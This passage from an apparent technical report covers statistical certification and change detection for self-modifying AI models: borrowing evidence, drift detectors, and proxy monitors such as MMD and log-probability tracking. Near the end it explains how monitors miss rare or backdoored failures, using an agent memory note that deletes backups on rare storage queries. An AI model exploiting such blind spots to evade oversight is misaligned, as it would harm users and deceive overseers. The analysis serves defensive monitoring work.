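A fixed reference also helps when each update provably affects only a small share of traffic. Suppose ten updates each affect a different 1%, and together they are allowed to add at most one failure per 200,000 queries. If each update gets a tenth of this allowance, testing it takes about 60,000 queries, or 600,000 for all ten. Alternatively, the tester can compare each version with the original on all the traffic affected so far. This takes 6,000 queries for the first version and 60,000 for the tenth, or about 330,000 in total, while certifying all ten versions from scratch would take three million. The advantage shrinks as the updates affect more of the traffic. By the fiftieth update, half the traffic is affected, and the comparison takes 300,000 queries, as many as certifying that version from scratch.

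## Relying on the judgement that the new version is no worse

A developer who rewords one sentence in a prompt usually expects the new version to fail about as rarely as the old one. Routers, fixed action lists and paired runs let a tester check that expectation, but they do not suit every change. The alternative, which statisticians call *borrowing*, is to treat the expectation itself as evidence and use the old version's clean record to shorten the new version's test.

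### Borrowing through a prior belief

Borrowing usually relies on Bayesian statistics. The tester starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results to get a *posterior*. To borrow, the tester builds the prior from the incumbent's record. Methods differ in how much weight they give that record.

*Pooling* treats the queries of both versions as one sample, which assumes that both fail at the same rate. If the incumbent has completed 300,000 queries without a failure, the candidate meets the threshold of one in 100,000 before it has run any queries.

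A *power prior* discounts the old record by a weight w between 0 and 1, so that each old query counts as a fraction w of a new one. At w = 0.5, the 300,000 old queries count as 150,000 new ones, and the tester has to run the other 150,000 on the candidate. The tester is assuming that w correctly measures how relevant the old record is to the candidate.

A *hierarchical model* treats the failure rates of all versions as random draws from one population and estimates how widely they vary. The less they seem to vary, the more the tester borrows from the old versions' results. The model assumes that the new version comes from the same population as the old ones. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, describe the model as a way to learn how good a development process is, but warn that similarity is hard to demonstrate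 for software. Medical researchers have the same problem. According to *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting*, trial results for a device can vary substantially because the device changes from one generation to the next.

Some methods automatically borrow less from the old results when the new ones conflict with them. This gives little protection against rare failures, because a conflict shows up only once the candidate fails. A candidate that fails once in 10,000 queries, ten times the permitted rate, has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 queries without a failure. Its record then matches the incumbent's, so the method borrows heavily.

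### Why borrowing gives up strict error control

A power prior shortens the test, so a candidate whose failure rate is exactly at the threshold passes more often. The error rates below are for an incumbent with 300,000 clean queries.

| Weight of the old record | Clean queries needed from the candidate | Chance that a version at the threshold passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 150,000 | 22% |
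| 0.9 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

No method of borrowing avoids this. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) proves that borrowing cannot make a test more likely to detect a real effect while the test keeps strict control of false positives. The old results are fixed before the new test begins, so any borrowing rule amounts to a list of the new results that lead to a pass. For simple counts of successes or failures, the *uniformly most powerful test* has the best possible list at its error level. This test ignores the old data, and a borrowing rule held to the same level can at most match it.

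They illustrate the proof with a planned trial in 40 children, which succeeds if it shows that more than 20% of such patients respond to a treatment. Without borrowing, success requires 13 responders, and the false-positive rate is 4.3%. If the true response rate is 30%, the trial succeeds 42% of the time. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults had responded. Counting the adult results at half weight lowers the requirement to 12 children, which raises the false-positive rate to 8.8% and the chance of success to 56%. Using a weight that adapts to the agreement between the trials lowers the requirement to 11, which raises the false-positive rate to 16% and the chance of success to 69%. Once the researchers tighten the criterion to bring false positives back below 5%, both methods require 13 responders again.

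The lower bound for sequential tests leads to the same conclusion about rare failures. It holds for every procedure that keeps its error rate within the set level for every bad version, whatever the tester knows about earlier versions, so a flawless candidate still needs about 300,000 queries.

Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues do not advise against borrowing. They argue that the important question is whether the earlier information can be trusted, because good information reduces the chance of a wrong decision in the case at hand. In *Bayesian methods*, an analysis plan for the TIGRIS sepsis trial, researchers use an earlier trial to increase the chance of detecting a benefit and openly accept that the false-positive rate will exceed 5%. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows such designs in some circumstances.

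Borrowing earlier test results is riskier for a self-modifying model than for a drug, because a drug stays the same between trials while each new version of the model has changed. A tester who borrows can report a degree of belief that the new version is safe, but can no longer guarantee that a bad version has at most a 5% chance of being certified.

### When a failed version counts against its successor

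Earlier results can also be evidence against a new version. If a version fails its test and the developer repairs it, the usual practice is to treat the repaired version as new and repeat the original test. This ignores the failure, though it looks cautious because it also gives no credit for the clean queries that came before.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this practice after discussions about the protection software of a nuclear reactor. The requirement was 99% confidence that the software fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. A tester who starts with all failure rates equally plausible needs 4,602 demands without a failure. With one failure, the tester needs 6,635 demands in total, wherever in the sequence it happened. The length of the next test therefore depends on when the first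 one failed:

| Demand on which the first test failed | Failure-free demands needed in the next test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

Restarting the test after a failure is too lenient if the failure came before demand 2,033, and stricter than necessary if it came later. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 queries with no failures, or 474,000 with one. At that threshold, restarting the test is too lenient if the failure came within about the first 175,000 queries.

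This rule has a weakness of its own. If the repairs leave the failure rate unchanged, it produces the same series of extended tests that eventually passes every version exactly at the threshold. Littlewood and Wright prefer a different requirement, which concerns the chance that the system gets through its next t demands without a failure. After n demands with j failures, that chance is about

(n / (n + t))^(j + 1).

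To keep it constant as failures accumulate, n has to grow roughly in proportion to j + 1. Each failure therefore adds at least one full test to the total, and even a failure on the last demand makes the next test slightly longer than the first. This rule also limits wrong certificates much better. If the running example requires 300,000 queries in total with no failures, 600,000 with one and 900,000 with two, a version exactly at the threshold passes at these stages with probabilities of 5%, 0.7% and 0.2%. Its total chance of passing is only about 6%, even if testing never stops.

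Both rules assume that a repair leaves the true failure rate unchanged. Littlewood and Wright consider this cautious because it ignores the benefit of removing the fault, but they admit that it is not cautious enough to cover a bad repair, which could make the system worse by any amount. A lifetime error budget does not need the assumption. Under the schedule 6δ/(π²k²), the second test requires 488,000 clean queries, regardless of when the first test failed or what the repair did.

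### Putting a number on "no worse"

Testers who want credit for a good incumbent can state how confident they are that the candidate is at least as good. Littlewood and colleagues define this confidence as

c = P(p_new ≤ p_old),

where p_new and p_old are the failure rates of the new and old systems. They combine it with what the tester knows about the old system, using a method called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The tester states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then searches all the priors that fit those beliefs for the one that leads to the worst conclusion about the new system.

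Suppose the tester is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case expected failure rate of the new system is 0.00104. After 10,000 it is 0.00100, and no amount of further testing brings it below that. This is because the stated beliefs allow both systems to fail exactly once in 1,000 demands. They don't require the tester to give any probability to a lower rate, so in the worst case failure-free tests can't make a lower rate more likely.

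A tester can lower the floor by describing the old system's failure rate with a full probability distribution. The floor is then the rate r for which P(p_old < r) = 1 − c. The tester has doubt 1 − c that the new system is no worse than the old, and in the worst case this doubt falls exactly on the lowest values of p_old.

The table below applies the formula from Littlewood and colleagues to an incumbent with 300,000 clean queries and a tester who started with all failure rates equally plausible. The last column shows how many clean queries the candidate needs before its worst-case expected failure rate falls to one in 300,000. A tester who knew nothing about the incumbent would need 300,000 clean queries to reach the same expected rate.

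| Confidence c that the candidate is no worse | Floor on the expected failure rate | Clean queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 30 million | 21,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 2.8 million | 93,000 |
| 72% | 1 in 910,000 | 300,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 430,000 | 1.5 million |

High confidence that the new version is no worse considerably reduces the tester's work. If that confidence is below about 72%, the tester would do better to ignore the incumbent and start again. These are expected rates under stated beliefs, and they do not limit how often the procedure passes a bad version.

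Complete confidence might seem to make things simple. If the new system is certainly no worse, the tester could take the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one and update it with the new results. Littlewood and colleagues show that this is too optimistic. In one of their examples, the old system's failure rate follows a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, a standard curve for uncertain probabilities, with an average of about one in 1,000. After 100,000 runs of the new system without a failure, the simple method gives an expected failure rate of

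0.9 / (0.9 + 900 + 100,000) ≈ 0.0000089.

The worst case consistent with c = 1 is 0.0000263, about three times as high, because a partial improvement can make a bad system harder to detect. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs has almost no chance of completing 100,000 runs without a failure, so the test would rule it out. If the new version improves on it but still fails once in 27,500 runs, it has a 2.7% chance of passing. In the worst case, if the old version was bad, the new one improves to about this level, where the test is least able to exclude it, and if the old version was good, the new one does not improve at all.

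The floor disappears if the tester can defend a probability greater than 1 − c that the old system is *perfect*, meaning that it never fails. At 90% confidence, that probability must be above 10%. Such a claim may be reasonable for simple protection software whose code engineers can analyse completely. It is much harder to defend for a language model, which may fail on a prompt it has handled safely before.

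A prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that the worst-case prior depends on the claim, the test results and the statistical model. A tester who changes the claim, for example from an expected failure rate to the chance of a month without failures, has to search for the worst-case prior again.

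### When a long clean record works against the candidate

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extended the method from expected failure rates to the probability that the new version meets a threshold. Its most surprising result is that a very long failure-free record for the old version can increase the amount of testing the new one needs.

Their example is a self-driving car that moves to another city, but the formula also fits the running example. Suppose the tester is 90% confident that each version meets a design goal of one failure in ten million queries, and 95% confident that the candidate is no worse than the incumbent. The tester wants a 95% posterior probability that the candidate fails at most once in 100,000 queries. Let A be the number of clean queries from the incumbent and B the number from the candidate. In the worst case, the tester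 has to weigh these possibilities:

- Both versions fail once in ten million queries, with weight 0.85 × e^(−(A + B)/10,000,000).
- The incumbent is practically flawless and the candidate is just above the threshold, with weight 0.05 × e^(−B/100,000).
- Both versions are just above the threshold, with weight 0.05 × e^(−(A + B)/100,000).

The posterior probability is the weight of the first possibility divided by the sum of all three. If the tester uses no information about the incumbent, the candidate needs 76,000 clean queries, given the 90% confidence in the design goal. The incumbent's record and the claim that the candidate is no worse change this number as follows.

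| Clean queries from the incumbent | Clean queries needed from the candidate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 81,000 |
| 300,000 | 19,000 |
| 10 million | 112,000 |
| 30 million | 314,000 |

A moderate record helps because it makes it unlikely that both versions are bad. A very long one also makes it unlikely that the incumbent fails as often as once in ten million queries. That leaves the possibility of an almost flawless incumbent and a bad candidate, which the tester's stated beliefs don't rule out. Salako and colleagues found this effect with every form of the no-worse claim they tried, including one that applied separately to good and mediocre incumbents.

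The remedy is to find evidence that the candidate remains good when the incumbent is excellent. Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to choose whichever formulation needs the fewest queries instead. The incumbent version of a widely used assistant may handle tens of millions of queries without a failure within days, but under a statement such as "95% sure that it is no worse", that record has very little bearing on the next version.

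### What could justify high confidence in a self-modified model

The strongest arguments for a high c are structural, for example that the only change is an extra check that can veto unsafe actions. Even then, Salako and colleagues leave a little doubt, because added protection has occasionally made systems less safe. Most self-modifications change the model's behaviour directly, so structural arguments of this kind do not apply to them.

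For ordinary repairs and improvements, Salako and colleagues would base c on how often similar changes have made systems worse. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious value for bug fixes, since programmers' fixes succeed more often than they make things worse. With that value, the test in the running example takes 1.5 million queries, five times as many as starting afresh.

The record for AI models gives little reason to go much higher. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, while the original model gave none. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that agents can become less safe as they accumulate memories of earlier tasks, without anyone intending it.

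These cases show that narrow or well-meant changes can do broad harm, but not how often. A developer could estimate this by counting how many earlier updates were harmless. After n harmless updates in a row, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a track record supports a c of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight updates and 99% after 98. The formula assumes that the process producing the updates stays the same.

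The developer would also have to know that none of those updates made rare failures more common. If the versions fail about once in a million queries, observing even ten failures takes about ten million queries per version, far more than the 300,000 that borrowing is supposed to save. Benchmarks of a few hundred prompts take far fewer queries, but they can reveal only updates that have clearly damaged a model's safety.

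### Letting old results choose the bets and the queries

A tester can use the history of earlier versions and still control the error rate, as long as that history affects only how the test is run and not how much evidence a certificate requires. For example, the tester can use old results to choose the bets in a betting test.

A developer may also use old results to choose which candidate to test. *Flexible selection of a single treatment incorporating short‐term endpoint information* notes that researchers can use results from other trials to choose a treatment midway through a trial without increasing the false-positive rate. With ten candidates, the developer can likewise use everything known about earlier versions to pick one, then certify it on new queries at the full error level.

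Testers can also use earlier models' results to choose which questions to ask a new model. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) use these results to predict which questions the new model will get right, then choose the questions that should reveal most about its accuracy on the whole benchmark. Their method produces a valid confidence interval after a fixed number of queries. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) developed an anytime-valid version, so the tester can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

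Choosing questions unevenly would normally distort the result, so the method corrects for it. Let N be the number of questions, p_i the predicted chance that the model answers question i correctly, and q_i the probability of selecting that question. If the tester selects question i and observes the result z, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate of the model's accuracy is

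average prediction + (z − p_i) / (N × q_i).

The estimate gives more weight to questions that the tester is less likely to select. Averaged over the random choice of question, the selection probability q_i and the predictions cancel, leaving the model's true accuracy. The estimate is correct on average even if every prediction is wrong, but good predictions reduce its variation, so the interval shrinks faster. The tester may update the predictions after each query but must set them before making the next one.

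Hsu and Shekhar's experiments used synthetic data, and their results are only preliminary. No way of selecting questions was best in every setting, and the interval shrank more slowly when the new model differed more from the earlier ones. Choosing questions uniformly at random, combined with a betting test, was competitive throughout. One reason is that a question with a very small q_i can produce a huge correction, so the tester has to bet cautiously, which slows the accumulation of evidence.

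They aimed to measure accuracy on a fixed list of questions to within a few percentage points. For rare failures on new queries, history can help a tester choose a bet that needs close to the minimum number of queries, but it cannot lower that minimum as long as the queries are a plain random sample of real use.

### Rules that accept a no-worse claim

Regulators already accept claims that a changed system is no worse, though Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had put a number on c. The strictest rule is in IEC 61508, the standard for control systems. As Salako and colleagues describe it, a record of past use counts as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this excessive because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. French railway law is more permissive, requiring only that a change leave the system at least as safe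 as before.

In the United States, a manufacturer can often bring a medical device to market by showing that it is *substantially equivalent* to one already on sale. The earlier device may have been cleared in the same way, so each comparison can allow a small decline. The same problem, known as bio-creep, can occur in a series of software updates.

US law has also allowed *predetermined change control plans* since 2022. The manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan in advance. Changes that follow the plan need no new application. The law guards against gradual decline by allowing only the version from before those changes to serve as the comparison for later devices. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the initial assessment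 do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment.

Both schemes resemble declared change envelopes, since the developer must state in advance what will change. They suit a model that retrains on new data by a fixed method. For a model that devises its own modifications, they cover only the kinds of change the developer foresaw.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) lets a developer treat a model as *similarly safe or safer* than a reference model if the developer foresees no materially different risk scenarios, the model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and no known difference between the models could reasonably be expected to increase the risk. The developer can then skip the independent external evaluation that the code otherwise requires. The benchmarks measure capabilities that could make a model dangerous, so an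 update that raised the rate of a rare failure from one in a million to one in 10,000 could leave every score unchanged.

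## When the model changes during or between tests

Every certificate so far covers a version that stayed frozen throughout its test. A model that edits itself may change before the test ends. The company that hosts the model may also change the software it runs on, and users may start asking for different things. The tester then has results collected under several different failure rates and has to work out what can still be concluded from them.

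### Pooled results limit only an average

Suppose n queries in a row produced no failure, and the failure rate was p₁ on the first query, p₂ on the second and so on. The chance of this clean record was

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ) ≤ e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)) = e^(−n × average rate).

The zero-failure formula therefore still works, but only for the average failure rate. At a 5% error level, 300,000 queries without a failure rule out an average rate above one in 100,000, even if the model chose each change based on earlier results. The version running at the end may fail much more often than the average.

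Suppose ten versions answer 30,000 queries each. The first nine never fail, and the tenth fails on average once in 20,000 queries, five times the permitted rate. The average over all 300,000 queries is one failure in 200,000, and there is a 22% chance that the test produces no failures. The pooled certificate would then be true of the average, which is half the permitted rate, but everyone who uses the model from now on gets the tenth version. That version's own 30,000 failure-free queries support an upper limit of only one failure in 10,000.

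Pooling results across versions can hide a high failure rate in the newest one. If earlier versions completed ten million queries without a failure and the newest one fails 30 times in 300,000, the pooled upper limit is about four in a million. That is well below the threshold, although the newest version's failure rate is ten times the threshold. The pooled average is still useful for estimating how much harm the service has done so far, which might interest an insurer.

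Confidence sequences can also cover an average. A betting test with a fixed bet stays valid when the rate varies, but one whose bets change during the test may not. The bettor might bet heavily while the versions are sound and hardly anything afterwards, and keep the early winnings even though the average is now too high. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that this is why the usual betting bounds require a common mean. For the *running risk*, their term for the average over all queries so far, they use an empirical-Bernstein confidence sequence, which allows the mean to change.

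### When the failure rate can only rise slowly

Old results are better evidence about the present if something limits how fast the failure rate can rise. Suppose it rises by at most v per query, and the last W queries produced no failure. If the current rate is p, the rate i queries ago was at least p − v × i. Adding this up over the window gives at least W × p − v × W²/2 expected failures, so the chance of a clean window was at most

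e^(−(W × p − v × W²/2)).

Setting this equal to δ and solving for p gives an upper limit on the current rate:

p ≤ ln(1/δ)/W + v × W/2.

The first term shrinks as the window grows, because there is more evidence. The second term grows, because the evidence is older. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at W = √(2 ln(1/δ)/v), where the limit is √(2 ln(1/δ) × v). This is below the threshold p₀ only if

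v ≤ p₀² / (2 ln(1/δ)).

For the running example, the fastest drift at which certification is still possible is 1.67 × 10⁻¹¹ per query, and the best window at that speed is about 600,000 queries. With slower drift, a shorter window is enough:

| Largest rise in the failure rate over a million queries | Clean queries needed in the window |
|---|---|
| None | 300,000 |
| 0.5 in 100,000 | 326,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 367,000 |
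| 1.5 in 100,000 | 455,000 |
| 1.67 in 100,000 | 600,000 |
| More than 1.67 in 100,000 | no window is enough |

No analysis of the clean record could improve on the last row. If the failure rate climbs from zero to the threshold faster than this, the expected number of failures on the way is below three, so the model has more than a 5% chance of reaching the threshold without failing.

The 5% applies to a window chosen in advance. A tester who slides the window along and reports a new limit after every query has many chances to be wrong, and has to correct for them.

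Justifying a value for v is harder. It is sometimes possible when the model is frozen and only the traffic changes. Suppose requests about medication fail once in 1,000 and all other requests never fail. The overall rate reaches one in 100,000 when medication makes up 1% of traffic. The fastest permitted drift then corresponds to that share rising by 1.67 percentage points per million queries. The tester can count requests about medication directly, since they are common.

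Self-modification has no such limit, because a single edit can change the failure rate at once. To stay within that limit, a model that edited itself every 30,000 queries could add at most one failure per two million queries with each edit. Confirming that an edit met this condition would take about six million queries without a failure, 20 times as many as certifying the new version from scratch.

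### Drift detection is not certification

A *drift detector* watches a stream of results and raises an alarm when they no longer fit the assumption that nothing has changed. A certifying test assumes that the version is bad and passes it only on strong evidence that it isn't. When evidence is lacking, the test therefore issues no certificate, and the detector raises no alarm.

A detector finding no failures can't replace a certificate, because it would also find none if it weren't connected to the model. Even when it is connected, if an update raises the failure rate to one in 10,000 and the detector checks 1,000 queries a day, there is a 90% chance that it finds no failure on the first day.

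*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) describes a general way to build detectors from betting tests. It evaluates a detector by its *average run length*, the average number of queries until a false alarm if nothing changes, and its *detection delay*, the number of queries between a change and the alarm. Raising fewer false alarms means waiting for more evidence, which lengthens the delay.

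Suppose the tester wants to detect a rise in the failure rate from one to ten in 100,000. Imagine that a new bettor arrives before every query with one unit of money and bets that the rate has just risen. All the bettors keep staking everything they have. A failure multiplies their money by 10, because failures are ten times as likely after the rise, and a query without a failure multiplies it by about 0.99991. If M is the total before a bettor arrives and L is the multiplier for the next result, then

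new total = L × (M + 1).

This is the *Shiryaev–Roberts* procedure, and the tester raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit A. As long as the rate has not risen, no bettor can expect a profit, so on average the total is no larger than the amount staked, which is one unit per query. Reaching A therefore takes at least A queries on average, so a limit of one million gives an average run length of at least a million queries. The proof does not require the exact starting rate. If the true rate is below one in 100,000, the bettors lose money on average, and false alarms become rarer.

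An older procedure called *CUSUM*, which E. S. Page published in 1954, follows only the most successful bettor:

new total = L × max(M, 1).

When the rates before and after the change are known, CUSUM with the best limit for a given run length has the shortest possible worst-case delay. That limit may be difficult to find if conditions before the change were not stable. In that case, Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts, which at the same limit never raises the alarm later than CUSUM and still has the guaranteed run length. Both totals are what they call *e-detectors*, running measures whose average at any stopping time is at most the average number of queries made by then.

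### How long detection takes

For very long run lengths, the shortest possible delay is approximately

ln(average run length) / kl(new rate‖old rate),

where kl is again the relative entropy between two failure rates. For a rise from one to ten in 100,000, each query provides on average

0.0001 × ln(10) − 0.00009 ≈ 0.00014

units of evidence. With at most one false alarm per million queries, the delay is ln(1,000,000)/0.00014, or about 98,000 queries. A doubling from one to two in 100,000 provides only 0.0000039 units per query.

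| Rise in the failure rate | Delay with a run length of 1 million | Delay with a run length of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 in 100,000 | 98,000 | 131,000 |
| From 1 to 2 in 100,000 | 3.6 million | 4.8 million |

The delay of 3.6 million queries can't be right, because a detector that raises a false alarm about once in a million queries will not take that long to raise an alarm after the failure rate has doubled. The formula is accurate only if the run length is far longer than the delay, and for rare failures it is too pessimistic. While nothing fails, the new money coming in and the small losses on each query balance at a total of about 11,000 units, but the formula assumes the bettors have only one unit when the change happens. From 11,000 units, the total has to grow only about 90-fold to reach a million, and three failures close together are typically enough.

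Solving the recursion for a Shiryaev–Roberts detector with a limit of one million gives an average delay of about 31,000 queries for the tenfold rise and about 290,000 for the doubling. The detector for a doubling may average as many as one false alarm per million queries, so its alarms are weak evidence of a change. Multiplying the run length by 100 would make an alarm more credible and add only a third to the delay in the formula.

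Detecting a large jump in the failure rate thus takes far fewer queries than certifying a version, and the queries can come from real use, but someone has to judge every output. If the tester relies on complaints instead and users report one failure in ten, each query provides a tenth as much evidence. By the same formula, the delay in detecting the tenfold rise then grows from 98,000 to nearly a million queries, and the changed model is in use throughout.

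A tester might prefer to limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm. Shin and colleagues show how to do this by giving later bettors less money, so that the total paid in never exceeds one unit. But the detection delay then grows with the age of the system, because bettors who arrive shortly before a late change have very little to stake. In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) give the bettor who arrives before query s an amount that shrinks only slightly faster than 1/s. With these amounts and a 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm, the approximate formula gives a delay of about 180,000 queries for a tenfold rise that occurs after ten million queries.

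A fixed horizon is less demanding. With a limit of A, the chance of a false alarm within the first m queries is at most m/A. A tester who wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in the next ten million queries can set A to 200 million, which gives a delay of about 136,000 queries.

Saha and Ramdas also cover the case where the tester doesn't know what was normal before the change. Their detector tests the data against every possible unchanging distribution and raises an alarm only if the data contradict all of them. It can detect a change in either direction, but it needs a certified starting point, because a stream that was bad from the first query contains no change to detect.

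### Watching ordinary behaviour instead

Because failures are so rare, a detector that relies on them needs many queries to detect a change. A tester can instead monitor a feature of every response, such as its tone, wording or token probabilities, and hope that a dangerous change also affects that feature. Such a proxy can reveal a change within a few hundred queries.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send the same prompts to a baseline model and to the current one. An automatic scorer rates each response between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network then bets that the two sets of scores follow different distributions, and after each batch it learns from the results how to bet on the next one. The test raises an alarm when the winnings reach 20 times the stake, which limits the chance of a false alarm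 to 5% however long it runs. If b is the baseline's score, b′ the current model's score and φ the network's output, each pair of responses multiplies the winnings by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

Here ε is a tolerance. Dividing by e^ε makes the network lose money on average unless the two distributions differ by more than ε.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned three models with seven to eight billion parameters to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each along the way. For Llama 3, the test detected the change even in the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs of 2,000 prompts. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, the test raised false alarms in less than 5% of runs.

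Fine-tuning Llama 3 on each of five groups of ordinary language tasks also raised its average toxicity. The largest rise came from a group that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, and it exceeded the rise in a model deliberately trained to refuse less. The test detected all five changes when the tolerance was set to the difference that new sampling settings alone would cause. Comparing translation quality between Llama 3 and a multilingual model took only about 100 prompts.

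These low numbers depend on the behaviour being common. If the scorer reported only failure or no failure, the same kind of bet could win money only when exactly one of the two models failed. Even with the best bet, detecting a rise from one to ten failures in 100,000 would take about 70,000 prompts, each run on both models.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text directly, without a scorer. They wanted to know whether companies that sell access to an open model really run the published weights. Their test asks for about ten responses to each of 25 prompts and does the same with a trusted copy. It then calculates the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

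average similarity within the first sample + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the two.

If both samples come from the same distribution, responses are as similar across samples as within them, and the result is close to zero. Similarity is the number of positions at which two responses have the same token. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. It also flagged 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each.

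One result suggests that narrow changes to a model can be detected through unrelated behaviour. After fine-tuning on computer code, a Llama 3 model wrote measurably different continuations of Wikipedia articles. A test of these continuations detected the change more than half the time after just 42 training steps.

Comparing token probabilities is far cheaper where the service provides them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and request one token, along with the probabilities of the most likely candidates. The probabilities fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the test averages ten requests from each period and checks whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They also built 58 modified variants of each of five open models and measured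 how often a changed model got a higher test score than an unchanged one. This happened 91.5% of the time with their test, 67% with model equality testing and 88% with a benchmark of algebra questions. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year with their test, $146 with model equality testing and $332 with the benchmark.

Hourly checks of 189 services over more than four months found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with openly published weights. None of the four companies asked about earlier suspected changes confirmed one. Two did not reply, and two said they couldn't share details.

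The method requires token probabilities, which 23% of the reachable services on a large marketplace revealed. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid this requirement by using *border inputs*, prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time, and a small change to its weights has no visible effect. On a border input it alternates between the two tokens, and even a very small change can break the tie. To find border inputs, the researchers send random prompts three times each and keep those that produce different answers, which takes fewer than 1,500 requests for most services. The border-input method was about as accurate as tracking probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as other methods that see only the output.

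In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified the problem, which shows why someone should check for such changes. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to an agent's choice of tools. It puts the agent in a fixed set of situations and compares how often it picks each option. These choices are closer to what an agent might do wrong than the wording of its replies is.

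Podkopaev and Ramdas consider many changes harmless, so their test measures the error rate itself. It raises an alarm only when a lower confidence limit on the current error rate exceeds an upper limit on the original rate plus a tolerance. The tester can also use a fixed threshold in place of the original rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on a network trained to read handwritten digits, using distorted images. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, only shifting the position of the digits consistently set off the alarm, although this looked like the mildest distortion to a human eye.

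This test needs the correct answers, though they can arrive late, and for rare failures it is as slow as any other test that counts them. It can be even slower if it tracks the average over all queries. Suppose a model has answered a million queries at half the permitted failure rate, and the rate then jumps to twice the permitted one. The average takes another 500,000 queries just to reach the threshold. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention a remedy proposed by Gary Lorden in 1971: start a new test at every query and raise an alarm as soon as any of them does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average number of queries before a false alarm is at least 1/δ.

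### Two ways a proxy can mislead

A rare failure can appear while ordinary behaviour stays the same. Suppose an agent saves a note to its memory that tells it to delete old backups when the disk is full, and the software loads this note only for requests about storage. One query in 10,000 is about storage and arrives when the disk is full, and on that query the agent destroys data. On nearly all other queries, the model receives the same input as before, so its tone, wording and token probabilities are unchanged. Sending the letter "x" would never reveal the problem. A test that compares responses from before and after the change on 2,000 random prompts has an 82% chance of including none that trigger the deletion. Even if one did, the other 1,999 pairs of responses would show no difference.

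Richter and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their test for isolated changes such as *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that only a specific trigger sets off. More sensitive statistics would not solve this. When similarity is scored from 0 to 1, the MMD can be as high as 2, but replacing one response in 10,000 changes it by at most 0.00000002.

The same problem limits tests designed to show similarity. An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that two distributions differ by at least a stated margin and rejects it only if there is enough evidence that the difference is smaller, so it has the same burden of proof as a certifying test. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) builds such tests from the MMD. Passing one is better evidence of similarity than a detector finding no change, but any margin wide enough to be practical would include the agent that deletes backups.

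A large, harmless change causes the opposite error. Suppose an update makes an assistant start every answer with a short summary. Nearly every response changes, so a test of wording or token probabilities raises an alarm almost immediately, though the failure rate may not have changed. While tracking token probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues saw one service suddenly return different tokens with the same probabilities as before, probably because of a superficial change in how it converted tokens to text. Their method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

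Alarms that respond to *any* difference are almost useless after an announced update to a self-modifying model, because everyone already knows that the model has changed. They are more useful between updates. A certificate requires the version to stay unchanged for 300,000 queries, which may take several days on a service that someone else runs. With little extra testing, an hourly check of token probabilities can reveal that the host has replaced the model halfway through. A tester who controls the files can do better by comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the weights, prompts, tools and memory before and after the test. The comparison would also have revealed the agent's new note.

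### What to do after an alarm

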